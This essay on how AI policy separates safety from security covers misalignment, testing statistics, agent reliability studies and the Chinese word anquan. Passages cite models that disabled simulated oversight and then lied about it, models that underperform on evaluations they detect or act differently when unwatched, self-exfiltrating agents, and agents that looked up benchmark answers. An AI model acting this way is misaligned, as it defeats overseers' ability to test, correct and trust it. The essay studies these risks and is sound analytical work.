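# Safety and security in AI policy: what is lost when one word covers both accidents and attacks

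## What do "safety" and "security" mean, and where does a misaligned AI fit?

AI safety and AI security are fields that deal with the harm AI can do. Roughly, safety work deals with systems that injure people or damage their surroundings, while security work deals with people who attack systems, steal from them or misuse them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and computing separated the two subjects long before chatbots existed, and each subject has its own standards and methods. In AI policy, however, governments, standards bodies and AI companies often use one English word for both, and the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either.

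A system can do harm because it fails, as when a car's software misjudges a bend, or because an attacker has tampered with it. It can also do harm through misuse, when a person deliberately uses it to hurt others, or through misalignment, when it pursues aims or follows patterns of behaviour that its developers and users did not intend. Serious misalignment might end in loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. The vocabulary for accidents and attacks is old and fairly settled, but misalignment came later, and writers disagree about how to classify it. The choice may have practical effects, because an official who treats a problem as a security matter may use security tools, most of which engineers designed with a human opponent in mind.

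### Definitions from engineering

ISO/IEC Guide 51, published by two international standards bodies for people who write safety provisions into other standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Zhao (2026), a researcher at Wuhan University, reports this definition in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), a proposal on Chinese terminology. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare but severe event can be intolerable while a trivial daily one is tolerable.

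How much risk is tolerable is as much a political question as a technical one. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their long experience with critical systems such as flight control, where engineers may have to show that the probability of a critical failure is below one in a billion per hour. Yet societies accept deaths on the road that they would not accept in the air, and by one judgement that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver. They also warn that a minor risk may become intolerable once a widely used system repeats it on a vast scale.

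Practice, rather than the wording of Guide 51, limits safety to accidents. Zhao lists the usual sources of safety risk as component failures, performance limits, design defects, operator errors and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and contrasts these with an adversary who has a goal and adapts. Even this narrower tradition includes misuse that the designer could have foreseen.

The standard reference for security is ISO/IEC 27000, which covers only information security. It requires preserving three properties: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (nobody alters it without authority) and availability (it is there when its users need it). A thief who copies an AI company's model breaches confidentiality. A saboteur who adds false examples to the training data breaches integrity, and an attacker who floods the service with requests until it stops responding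 breaches availability. Zhao's own account of security is wider and also covers physical protection, supply chains, insiders and the abuse of access rights.

These definitions overlap. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk of harm caused by a system, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Security is the protection of systems, data and people against deliberate attack, theft or misuse. A chatbot that helps a terrorist is a failure of both safety and security. Assigning each harm to only one category requires a further rule, and two are in common use.

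### Sorting by intent and sorting by direction

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. The three Ohio State University researchers define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. An attack, in their account, has three elements: an asset worth having, an adversary who wants to obtain or spoil it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in.

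They explain the difference with an example. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob runs the formula on whatever arrives. If his number does not match Alice's, noise has corrupted something. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her altered version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), whose formula also takes a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Noise and Eve may do exactly the same damage to the text, but they call for different defences because only Eve can work around a defence.

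Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm that a system may do to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. They say this is how engineers of critical systems classically use the words, whereas the AI community uses "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. They describe safety as a matter of "unintended" consequences, but they include consequences that rogue users set off, so they presumably mean unintended by the designers.

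A rule about direction requires a boundary between inside and outside. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on one because hazards lie in the environment, so safety makes sense only for a particular system in a particular setting. The US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. General-purpose AI models fit this approach badly because their developers do not know where customers will deploy them.

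Zhao finds the rule illuminating but calls it "not a complete definition", because one incident can involve harm in both directions. A hacker who disables a train's brakes harms the system, and the train then harms its passengers. Safety measures can also weaken security. Remote diagnostic links and emergency maintenance passwords, for example, give intruders new ways in. Lin and colleagues describe similar interactions in AI, where an attacker can exploit a known bias in a model to spread disinformation, and fixing one flaw can create another. Both sides of this literature treat safety and security as linked, but they disagree about how to name the parts before studying how they interact.

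### Five cases under both tests

The table shows these differences in particular cases. An "agent" here is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or sending messages, with little human supervision. "Weights" are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's behaviour.

| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car misreads a road and crashes | Safety: nobody meant any harm | Safety: the car harms its surroundings |
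| A thief copies a model's weights | Security: the thief means to steal | Security: an outsider harms the system |
| A user extracts weapons advice from a chatbot | Security: the user is malicious | Safety: the harm falls on the public |
| An agent deletes a database by mistake | Safety: nobody meant any harm | Safety, if the database lies outside the system |
| An agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to attack | Safety, if only human intent counts | Safety for the agent's operator, security for the server's owner |

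The car and the thief are easy to classify, but weapons advice is harder. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a non-technical guide still in draft, treats it as a security issue. He distinguishes settings in which no party is malicious from settings in which at least one is, and a user who wants to build a weapon is malicious. Classified by the direction of harm, it is a safety issue, because the model keeps its weights and goes on running while other people are put in danger. One could reply that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, is itself a harm that the environment does to the system. In that case the incident is a security failure when the prompt succeeds and a safety failure when somebody uses the advice.

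Intentions are also not always easy to read. Rescorla calls the boundary "somewhat blurry", partly because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Honest users learn to push back, perhaps by pleading that they will lose their jobs, and their prompts start to look like a jailbreaker's. Other users ask for something forbidden without knowing that the rule exists. Rescorla also finds a grey area among companies. A provider that tunes its product to hold people's attention may not intend to hurt them, but may choose to ignore evidence that the product does.

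Lin and colleagues deal with such cases by dividing misuse in two. Misuse in a safety context includes a patient relying on false medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data. Misuse in a security context includes an attacker getting a model to write malicious code by planting hidden instructions in the text it reads. The division is consistent with their rule, but it stretches the word "misuse", because the patient is not misusing anything in the ordinary sense. If "misuse" means deliberate harm, all of it falls under security.

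Rescorla describes a case similar to the deleted database, in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. He classes it as a safety problem because no one involved was malicious. Under the direction rule, the deleted database is also a safety problem if it counts as part of the agent's surroundings. But a company might reasonably regard the database as part of the service it has built around the agent. In that case, the system has damaged itself, and neither half of the direction rule applies.

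The break-in is harder still to classify, and it is no longer hypothetical. The server's owner sees an ordinary intrusion, in which something got in without permission and breached confidentiality, while the agent's operator sees a product that harmed its surroundings. Each is right about their own system. Intent does not settle the classification either. Lin and colleagues describe an attack as involving an asset, a vulnerability and an adversary. Here the server is the asset and its weak point is the vulnerability, but there is no adversary unless the agent itself counts as one. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and insiders, all of them human.

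### An umbrella with divisions under it

One solution is to define safety broadly instead of dividing the field between safety and security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Under these definitions, weapons advice is a safety matter whatever the user intends, and the theft of a model's weights remains a security matter.

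Lin and colleagues had objected to the same breadth in the 2025 edition, which counted the prevention of nefarious use as part of safety. They accept that a broad word can serve public debate and high-level policy, but worry that it makes techniques harder to match to risks, leaving research unfocused and regulation poorly targeted. The 2026 edition keeps the breadth, but its contents suggest that the worry is not decisive, because a report can use one broad word and still treat different harms separately. Bengio and colleagues use only "safety" in the title, but have separate chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows a similar pattern. Its subtitle includes the words "Reliable and Secure", and its contents list has a separate entry for assessing the risk of loss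 of control.

### Where misalignment goes

Misalignment, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, is an AI system's tendency to act against what people intend or value, or against their norms. It can arise from a goal that only approximates what the developer wanted. In one experiment they cite, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was right, but not at giving right answers. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

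Bengio and colleagues place loss of control in the chapter on malfunctions, next to problems of reliability. The coin experiment supports that choice, because nobody attacked the agent. It was wrong about its task, and a tester who thought of moving the coin would discover the mistake. But they also report a laboratory study in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Such a strong instruction makes the study poor evidence of how models behave unprompted, but the study does show that a system with no attacker behind it can behave in ways that defeat a safeguard, much as Eve defeats the checksum.

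The intent test fails for a misaligned AI because it does not separate whether a person means harm from whether something is working against the defences. Both are true in an attack and neither is true in an accident, but a misaligned system can work against the defences even when no person means harm. This does not require the system to be conscious. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of control purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. "Purpose" can likewise mean only that a system's outputs consistently favour some result, including when people try to prevent it.

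Classifying cases by the direction of harm works little better. If a misaligned agent hurts an outsider, the harm passes from the system to the outside, so the case counts as safety. If the agent switches off the monitor its developer built around it, the damage stays within the system, and the rule doesn't cover it.

Most writers who distinguish safety from security put misalignment under safety. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives alongside software bugs and specification errors, and they also count catastrophic harm from a future system with superhuman abilities as a safety problem. Rescorla agrees, arguing that an agent acts on the world only by generating text, some of which a surrounding program treats as a command. On his account, an agent that deletes an inbox has the same fault as one that writes an offensive reply, except that the bad output goes to a tool instead of a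 reader. He sees an extreme version of this fault even in the old thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine turns all natural resources into paperclips. This account works well for a single wrong command, but less well for a series of outputs that serve one end, such as disabling a monitor and then denying it.

The same problem appears in less formal writing. *For Policy's Sake*, an undated forum post by a lawyer in AI governance seeking help from technical readers, proposes that safety protects humans from AI and security protects AI from malicious humans. The post lists deceptive behaviour by goal-directed agents under safety, but it lists agents that copy themselves or smuggle out their own code under security, although no malicious human need be involved. One forum post is slight evidence, but the inconsistency is easy to understand, because code that leaves a company without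 permission looks like theft whether a person or an AI took it.

People can also cause loss of control deliberately. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe such control is wrong. This would be misuse, since the system would be doing what its user wanted. "Loss of control" is therefore an outcome that either misuse or misalignment can cause, and a document that uses the term may cover only one of these causes.

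### Four kinds of measure

What people do about a harm matters more than the heading they put it under, and the measures on offer fall into four kinds.

An adversary-focused measure is designed with an adaptive opponent in mind. In red-teaming, for example, testers attack a model as a hostile user would and change their approach whenever it refuses. The opponent may be an outsider, an insider, or the model itself. In the last case, researchers design safeguards to withstand the model's attempts to undermine them.

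A restriction measure limits what a system may do, whatever the cause of the problem. Sandboxing, for example, cuts off an agent's internet access or its permission to change files. Human approval before important actions and emergency shutdown are also restriction measures.

An alignment measure is meant to shape what a model aims at and how it behaves unprompted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those that score well.

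A reliability measure reduces unintended failure under ordinary conditions. With a confidence threshold, for example, a self-driving car slows down when its software's confidence in what the cameras show falls below a set level.

These four kinds do not correspond to the division between safety and security. Lin and colleagues put emergency shutdown under safety and access control under security, although both limit what can happen when something goes wrong. They put both alignment training and confidence thresholds under safety, although a system can reliably pursue the wrong aim. Readers therefore cannot tell from a policy document's label which measures it includes.

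Specialists also differ on which kind of safeguard deserves most trust. Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed corporate and national safety frameworks in 2024 and complained that mitigation in them consisted of adjusting the model itself, which they likened to a fox guarding the henhouse. They prefer a simple, separate component that checks the model's behaviour as it runs and that engineers can verify to a high standard. Rescorla reaches a compatible view from the security side. He writes that current best practice with agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. He applies this even where there is no attacker, because models are unpredictable there too. Such limits also make agents less useful, since an agent cannot do much work on a company's files without access to them. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards granting more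 access, especially where safeguards are expensive or slow to build.

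## Why do accidents, attacks and misaligned aims need different tests?

Suppose a chatbot has one fault, triggered by one request in a million, and customers send the chatbot ten million ordinary requests a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of requests multiplied by the probability of failure, so the company can expect about ten failures a day. If each failure is only a useless answer, the company may decide to accept them.

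Now suppose an attacker sends 100,000 random requests a day, drawn from the same mix as everyone else's. Hitting the fault takes a million tries on average, or ten days. The attacker has a 63% chance of finding it within ten days and a 95% chance within thirty. Once the attacker finds it, luck hardly matters, because they can send the same request 100,000 times a day. That would cause ten thousand times as many failures as ordinary use. A language model's answers vary, so the request may not work every time, but even if it worked one time in ten, it would cause 10,000 failures a day.

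If engineers make the fault ten times rarer, accidental failures fall from ten a day to one. An attacker who guesses at random needs 100 days instead of ten, or ten days with ten accounts, but can then do as much damage as before. Real attackers would probably be faster because they learn from each refusal.

A misaligned model could invalidate this arithmetic even without an attacker. For example, it might misbehave only when its input suggests that nobody is checking its work. Such inputs might make up one in a million requests in ordinary use and never appear in the company's tests, so running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

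The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to the danger. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. An engineer worried about accidents should fix the five-year fault first and might reasonably leave the others alone, but an attacker who discovers a 5,000-year fault can use it immediately.

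Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe this difference mathematically. They say that many safety problems involve minimising risk over a fairly stable distribution of natural events, whereas security problems are "min-max games". If *L*(*θ*, *x*) is the loss when system *θ* receives input *x*, the two problems look like this:

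- Safety: choose *θ* to minimise the average of *L*(*θ*, *x*), with *x* drawn from ordinary use.
- Security: choose *θ* to minimise the maximum of *L*(*θ*, *x*), with *x* chosen by an attacker.

A one-in-a-million input barely affects the average harm unless its consequences are enormous, but it may determine the maximum harm. An attacker can also look for a new input after each repair, so defenders have to solve the security problem repeatedly.

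### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose testers send the chatbot 3,000 requests and it fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3000. When *p* is 0.1%, this is about 5%. So either the failure rate is below 0.1%, or the testers got a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this the rule of three because, after *n* clean tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

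A limit of 0.1% may not be very reassuring, because it allows up to 10,000 failures in ten million daily requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. A run of 3,000 tests has only a 0.3% chance of finding the fault in the opening example.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies similar mathematics to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. For a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, 299 clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no harmful answer, are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model below 5%. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is more than large enough for this. But a clean AdvBench result can hardly distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by only 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Kaur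 concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Benchmarks are therefore still worth using, but they should not be cited as proof that a catastrophe will not happen.

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. A system's operational profile is the mix of requests and conditions it meets in use. Zhao points out that two people can use the same program and experience different failure rates because they ask it for different things. He distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults by concentrating on hard or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which imitates ordinary use to estimate how often the system will fail. Testers can combine the two if they know how much they have over-represented the hard cases and correct for it. They also need independent tests, an accurate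 way of recognising failures and an unchanged system, since an update to the model can invalidate the result.

An attacker breaks the assumption that tests resemble use, because the attacker chooses each request after seeing what the defences stop. Testers can't correct for this because they don't know how often each attack will arrive, but they can attack the model themselves. Kaur calculates that the value of such a test depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a red team's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to shift the odds as far between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. But if the team also succeeds against 90% of safe models, a failed campaign provides no evidence either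 way.

Kaur chose these percentages for illustration and did not measure them on real teams. Testers seldom know how many safe and unsafe models their methods would break. A failed attack is also little evidence that a model would withstand an attacker with better methods or more time.

A model that behaves differently when tested breaks the same assumption in another way. The test requests may be perfect copies of ordinary ones, but the answers no longer indicate what the model will do once deployed. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model follows one policy whenever its input looks like a test, 3,000 clean answers all result from that policy and are not independent pieces of evidence. More tests of the same kind can only provide information about that policy.

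A red team that searches for prompts to force bad behaviour may miss a model that misbehaves without being forced. Testing for misaligned aims means varying the signs that the model is being tested, as well as the requests. Researchers could, for example, give a model the same task with and without clues that it is being watched, and compare its behaviour. The comparison works only if they remove the clues the model uses.

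### Hazard analysis and threat modelling

Before running a test, someone has to decide what might go wrong. Safety engineers usually do this by hazard analysis and security engineers by threat modelling.

Hazard analysis starts with the ways a system could hurt people or damage its surroundings. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers consider how each component might fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they work backwards from an accident to its causes. Suppose a car crashes only if its main brake and its backup fail on the same trip, and each fails on one trip in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both occur on one trip in a million.

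Threat modelling begins with what an opponent might want to steal, spoil or misuse. An attack tree can look like a fault tree, but its branches are steps an attacker could take, and the analyst asks how difficult each step is instead of how often it happens by chance. If both brakes accept commands through the same maintenance port, an intruder who reaches that port can disable them together, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

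| | Hazard analysis | Threat modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The system's design and setting, its intended use, and misuse that designers can foresee | Assets worth protecting, possible attackers and their abilities, and ways in |
| Evidence | Hazards covered, failure rates, and the share of faults that the system detects | Threats covered, attack routes blocked, vulnerabilities repaired, and tests of the defences |
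| Typical blind spot | A combination of events that is unlikely until somebody arranges it | Harm that occurs although nobody wants it |

Hazard analysis and threat modelling could both include misalignment. A hazard analyst could list "the model pursues an approximation of its goal" as a source of harm, and a threat modeller could treat the model as an untrustworthy insider. But misalignment is easy to overlook when analysts work from the usual list of components, which leads them to look for breakdowns, or the usual list of attackers, which leads them to think about people. Even an analyst who includes misalignment has no established failure rate for it to put in the fault tree.

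### A safety case with a gap

Engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets out a main claim, the reasoning behind it and the evidence for each step. In a method called Assurance 2.0, engineers also record "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong.

In his proposal for a separate Chinese word for security, Zhao illustrates the method with a self-driving car. According to the safety case, the car has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario that engineers have identified. The car receives software updates over the air and is supposed to check each one for a digital signature, which proves that the update came from the manufacturer. An attacker bypasses this check and installs an update that changes a perception threshold, perhaps the level of certainty at which the car treats a shape as an obstacle.

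The hazard analysis may have been excellent and the tests honest, but both describe software the car no longer runs. A security failure has invalidated a safety claim. Zhao argues that reviewers who see only "a safety problem" may ask whether the hazard analysis covers enough scenarios but not ask for a threat model, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on the companies that supply the software. The label makes them less likely to think of these security checks.

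The example is hypothetical, and Zhao doesn't cite a review in which it happened. The car industry may be better protected against the mistake than most, since it has separate standards for cybersecurity and for managing software updates. The example still shows that a safety case can be sound on its own terms and omit the evidence that everything else depends on.

Reviewers can also make the reverse error. If they are told that the car has "a security problem", they might ask for a threat model, hire people to attack the update system, and confirm that the signature check holds. None of this would reveal how often the car fails to detect a cyclist in low sun. Existing cybersecurity frameworks do not fully cover such failures in AI agents, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026),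 a submission to the US government.

### How often agents fail without an attacker

The research behind that submission suggests what a reviewer focused only on security would miss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI agents work under natural variation and ordinary faults, leaving out adversarial attacks and the alignment of the models' values.

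The first version of the study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, and used over 500 benchmark runs. The final version, published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They kept only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of data and asked the agents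 how confident they were in their results.

They combined the results into twelve metrics under four headings:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness: whether success survives broken tools, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will succeed.
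- Safety: how often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers use "safety" in an unusually narrow sense and keep it out of the overall reliability score so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. They used a language model to judge violations, which may introduce errors.

Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its range of 30% to 75% is out of date.

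Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page that accompanies the study, has the corrected scores:

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Telling its successes from its failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

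The most accurate agent reached 80.0% accuracy but scored just 0.54 at telling its successes from its failures. Most agents handled broken tools well but did worse when the same request was worded differently. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The size of the overall improvement depends partly on the scale, because accuracy and a composite score are different kinds of number. The study also covers only two benchmarks, each with one software set-up. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study's first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan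 acknowledge that a straight-line projection would make agents fully reliable in three years, but they doubt this will happen because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

They also think that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the rule of three, demonstrating the higher figure would take about 300,000 representative runs without a failure. Five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks give only 825 runs, and repeated attempts at the same task are not independent samples of an agent's future work.

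The team also found that a test can easily stop resembling real use. The agents could tell from some file names that they were working on GAIA, and a file they could access contained the correct answers. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. The researchers blocked these shortcuts in the final version. An agent can take such shortcuts without any hidden aim, but the effect on the evidence is similar, because a high score no longer predicts performance on a task whose answer isn't online.

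Later studies found similar inconsistency in other settings. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied some of the same metrics to five coding agents, which used models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents had to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. They succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%, and none seemed better than chance at identifying its own failures. In this small sample, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, which gives some support to the view that more capable agents will be more reliable.

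*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) reported that when agents repeated 50 tasks, their results varied on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) covers four tasks on which researchers repeatedly ran agents in the same configuration. In 42% of cases, an agent finished in some runs but not others.

These are tests for accidents, and a good score would not rule out misaligned aims or vulnerability to attack. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend. If an agent always pursued the same wrong aim, that consistency could even raise its reliability score.

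### Joining the fields without merging them

Engineers in older industries have had to combine safety and security evidence for some time. One approach, security-informed safety, has the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe", though Zhao explains that this doesn't mean the two properties are the same. Engineers start with an existing safety case and ask how a security failure would affect each of its claims. Guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority treats a safety case as incomplete if it leaves out the effects of security.

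In the car's safety case, this would mean adding a claim that only the manufacturer's software can run on the car. The security team would support the claim with a threat model and tests of the signature check. The safety team would then work out which of its claims depend on that one. If almost all do, the signature check deserves as much scrutiny as the brakes.

Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework focuses more on how the teams work together. Johnson and Kelly argue that joint work is difficult partly because the two professions have different processes, information, language and philosophies. They recommend that the teams work largely independently and exchange specific information at planned points. For the car, the safety team might share its list of hazards, and the security team might mark those an attacker could cause on purpose.

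Planned exchange would also reveal conflicts. When the security team discovers a vulnerability, it may want to repair every car that night. The safety team may want to repeat its tests first, because a change to the software can invalidate the old results. A single department with one checklist might settle this by habit, whereas two teams have to explain the risks of each choice. But a problem can go unnoticed if neither team puts it on the agenda. Zhao also reports that research on the interaction between safety and security has concentrated on how security affects safety and still lacks explicit models of how each affects the other.

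Qi and colleagues made an early case for managing both safety and security in AI. They wrote in May 2024, when experts were still disputing what the new US AI Safety Institute should cover, and their description of policy is now mainly of historical interest. They feared that academics might call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these included security, while officials used to a narrower meaning might leave it out. American research funding already separated the two. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while a defence research programme funded that work.

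Qi and colleagues proposed stating both objectives explicitly and judging each measure against the problem it was meant to solve. Alignment training, for example, made models less likely to cause harm by accident, although attackers could easily get round it with jailbreaks. They argued that the jailbreaks showed a lack of security but did not make the training worthless for safety. They also counted a jailbreak as a security failure even when the resulting bomb-making advice was impractical, because the same weakness would matter more in a more capable model.

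Qi and colleagues placed "uncontrolled rogue AIs" among the long-term concerns of safety. They recognised that safety work increasingly had to consider adversaries, but by that they meant people who attack AI systems. If a model might behave well only under observation, a joint safety case would need an explicit claim that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Neither a failure rate from ordinary use nor a list of blocked attacks would be enough to support it.

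## Does a language with one word lose the distinction?

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, but a Chinese engineer can still write a safety case for a driverless car and a threat model for its update system. Standards, translations and the experience of two older industries suggest that people can think separately about accidents and attacks without separate words, and that sharing a word causes smaller problems, mostly in titles, forms and indexes.

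### What *anquan* covers

Chinese writers usually show which kind of *anquan* they mean by putting another word in front of it. *Gongneng anquan* (功能安全) is functional safety, which concerns harm from electronic systems that malfunction. *Wangluo anquan* (网络安全) is cybersecurity, *shuju anquan* (数据安全) is data security and *guojia anquan* (国家安全) is national security. Four of the standards that Zhao discusses in his terminology proposal show the range:

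| Standard | Chinese title | In English |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 34590 | 道路车辆 功能安全 | Road vehicles: functional safety |
| GB/T 43267 | 道路车辆 预期功能安全 | Road vehicles: safety of the intended functionality |
| GB/T 40857 | 汽车网关信息安全技术要求及试验方法 | Technical requirements and test methods for cybersecurity of vehicle gateways |
| GB/T 22239 | 信息安全技术 网络安全等级保护基本要求 | Information security technology: basic requirements for classified protection of cybersecurity |

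Three of these apply to cars. GB/T 34590 covers faults, GB/T 43267 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, and GB/T 40857 covers attacks. Even the longer terms do not always match English ones. *Xinxi anquan* (信息安全) is translated as "cybersecurity" in the English title of GB/T 40857, but it normally means "information security".

Zhao objects that the longer terms leave the general categories without names. *Xitong anquan* (系统安全) can mean either system safety or system security. Defining "security" as information security plus cybersecurity would leave out attackers who trick staff into letting them in. The gap is most obvious in phrases that need both ideas, such as "security-informed safety", the engineering approach described earlier, which becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

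Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" when they put *anquan* into English, and they choose differently. A Chinese draft standard on generative AI had its own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the same draft and used "safety" in most places. The title of the final standard contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translated it once as part of "Cybersecurity" and once as "Safety".

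DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), a translation of excerpts from a Chinese report, uses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to illustrate concern about "security issues". Asimov wrote these fictional laws to stop robots from harming people, which most English-speaking researchers would call safety. Yet a Chinese network founded in February 2025 chose "safety" for its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), it describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name contains *anquan*, as the standard's does. The Chinese names therefore don't show that the standard is about attackers or that the association is about accidents, though a reader who saw only the English names might conclude both.

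The ambiguity may also have advantages. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, argues that the loosely defined term AI *anquan* has begun to include international concerns, especially about existential risk. A broad word can cover a new concern without a policy having to be renamed. But China Media Project cautions against assuming that Chinese and Western developers therefore care about the same risks, and a shared word is weak evidence that they do.

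### Is English unusual?

People often claim that English is unusual in having separate words for safety and security. German and Russian give this claim some support, since *Sicherheit* and *bezopasnost* (безопасность) can each mean either one. French and Japanese count against it.

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but industries do not use them consistently. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means safety and *sécurité* means security, while in aviation the meanings are reversed.

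Japanese writes *anzen* with the same two characters as Chinese *anquan*, but the nuclear field has borrowed a second word, *sekyuriti*, from English. The glossary of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) gives *kaku sekyuriti* (核セキュリティ) for "nuclear security". Horibe (堀部, 2023) uses *anzen* and *sekyuriti* side by side for "safety and security" in *核セキュリティをめぐる2022年の動向* ("Trends in Nuclear Security in 2022"), a presentation on the year's attacks and thefts.

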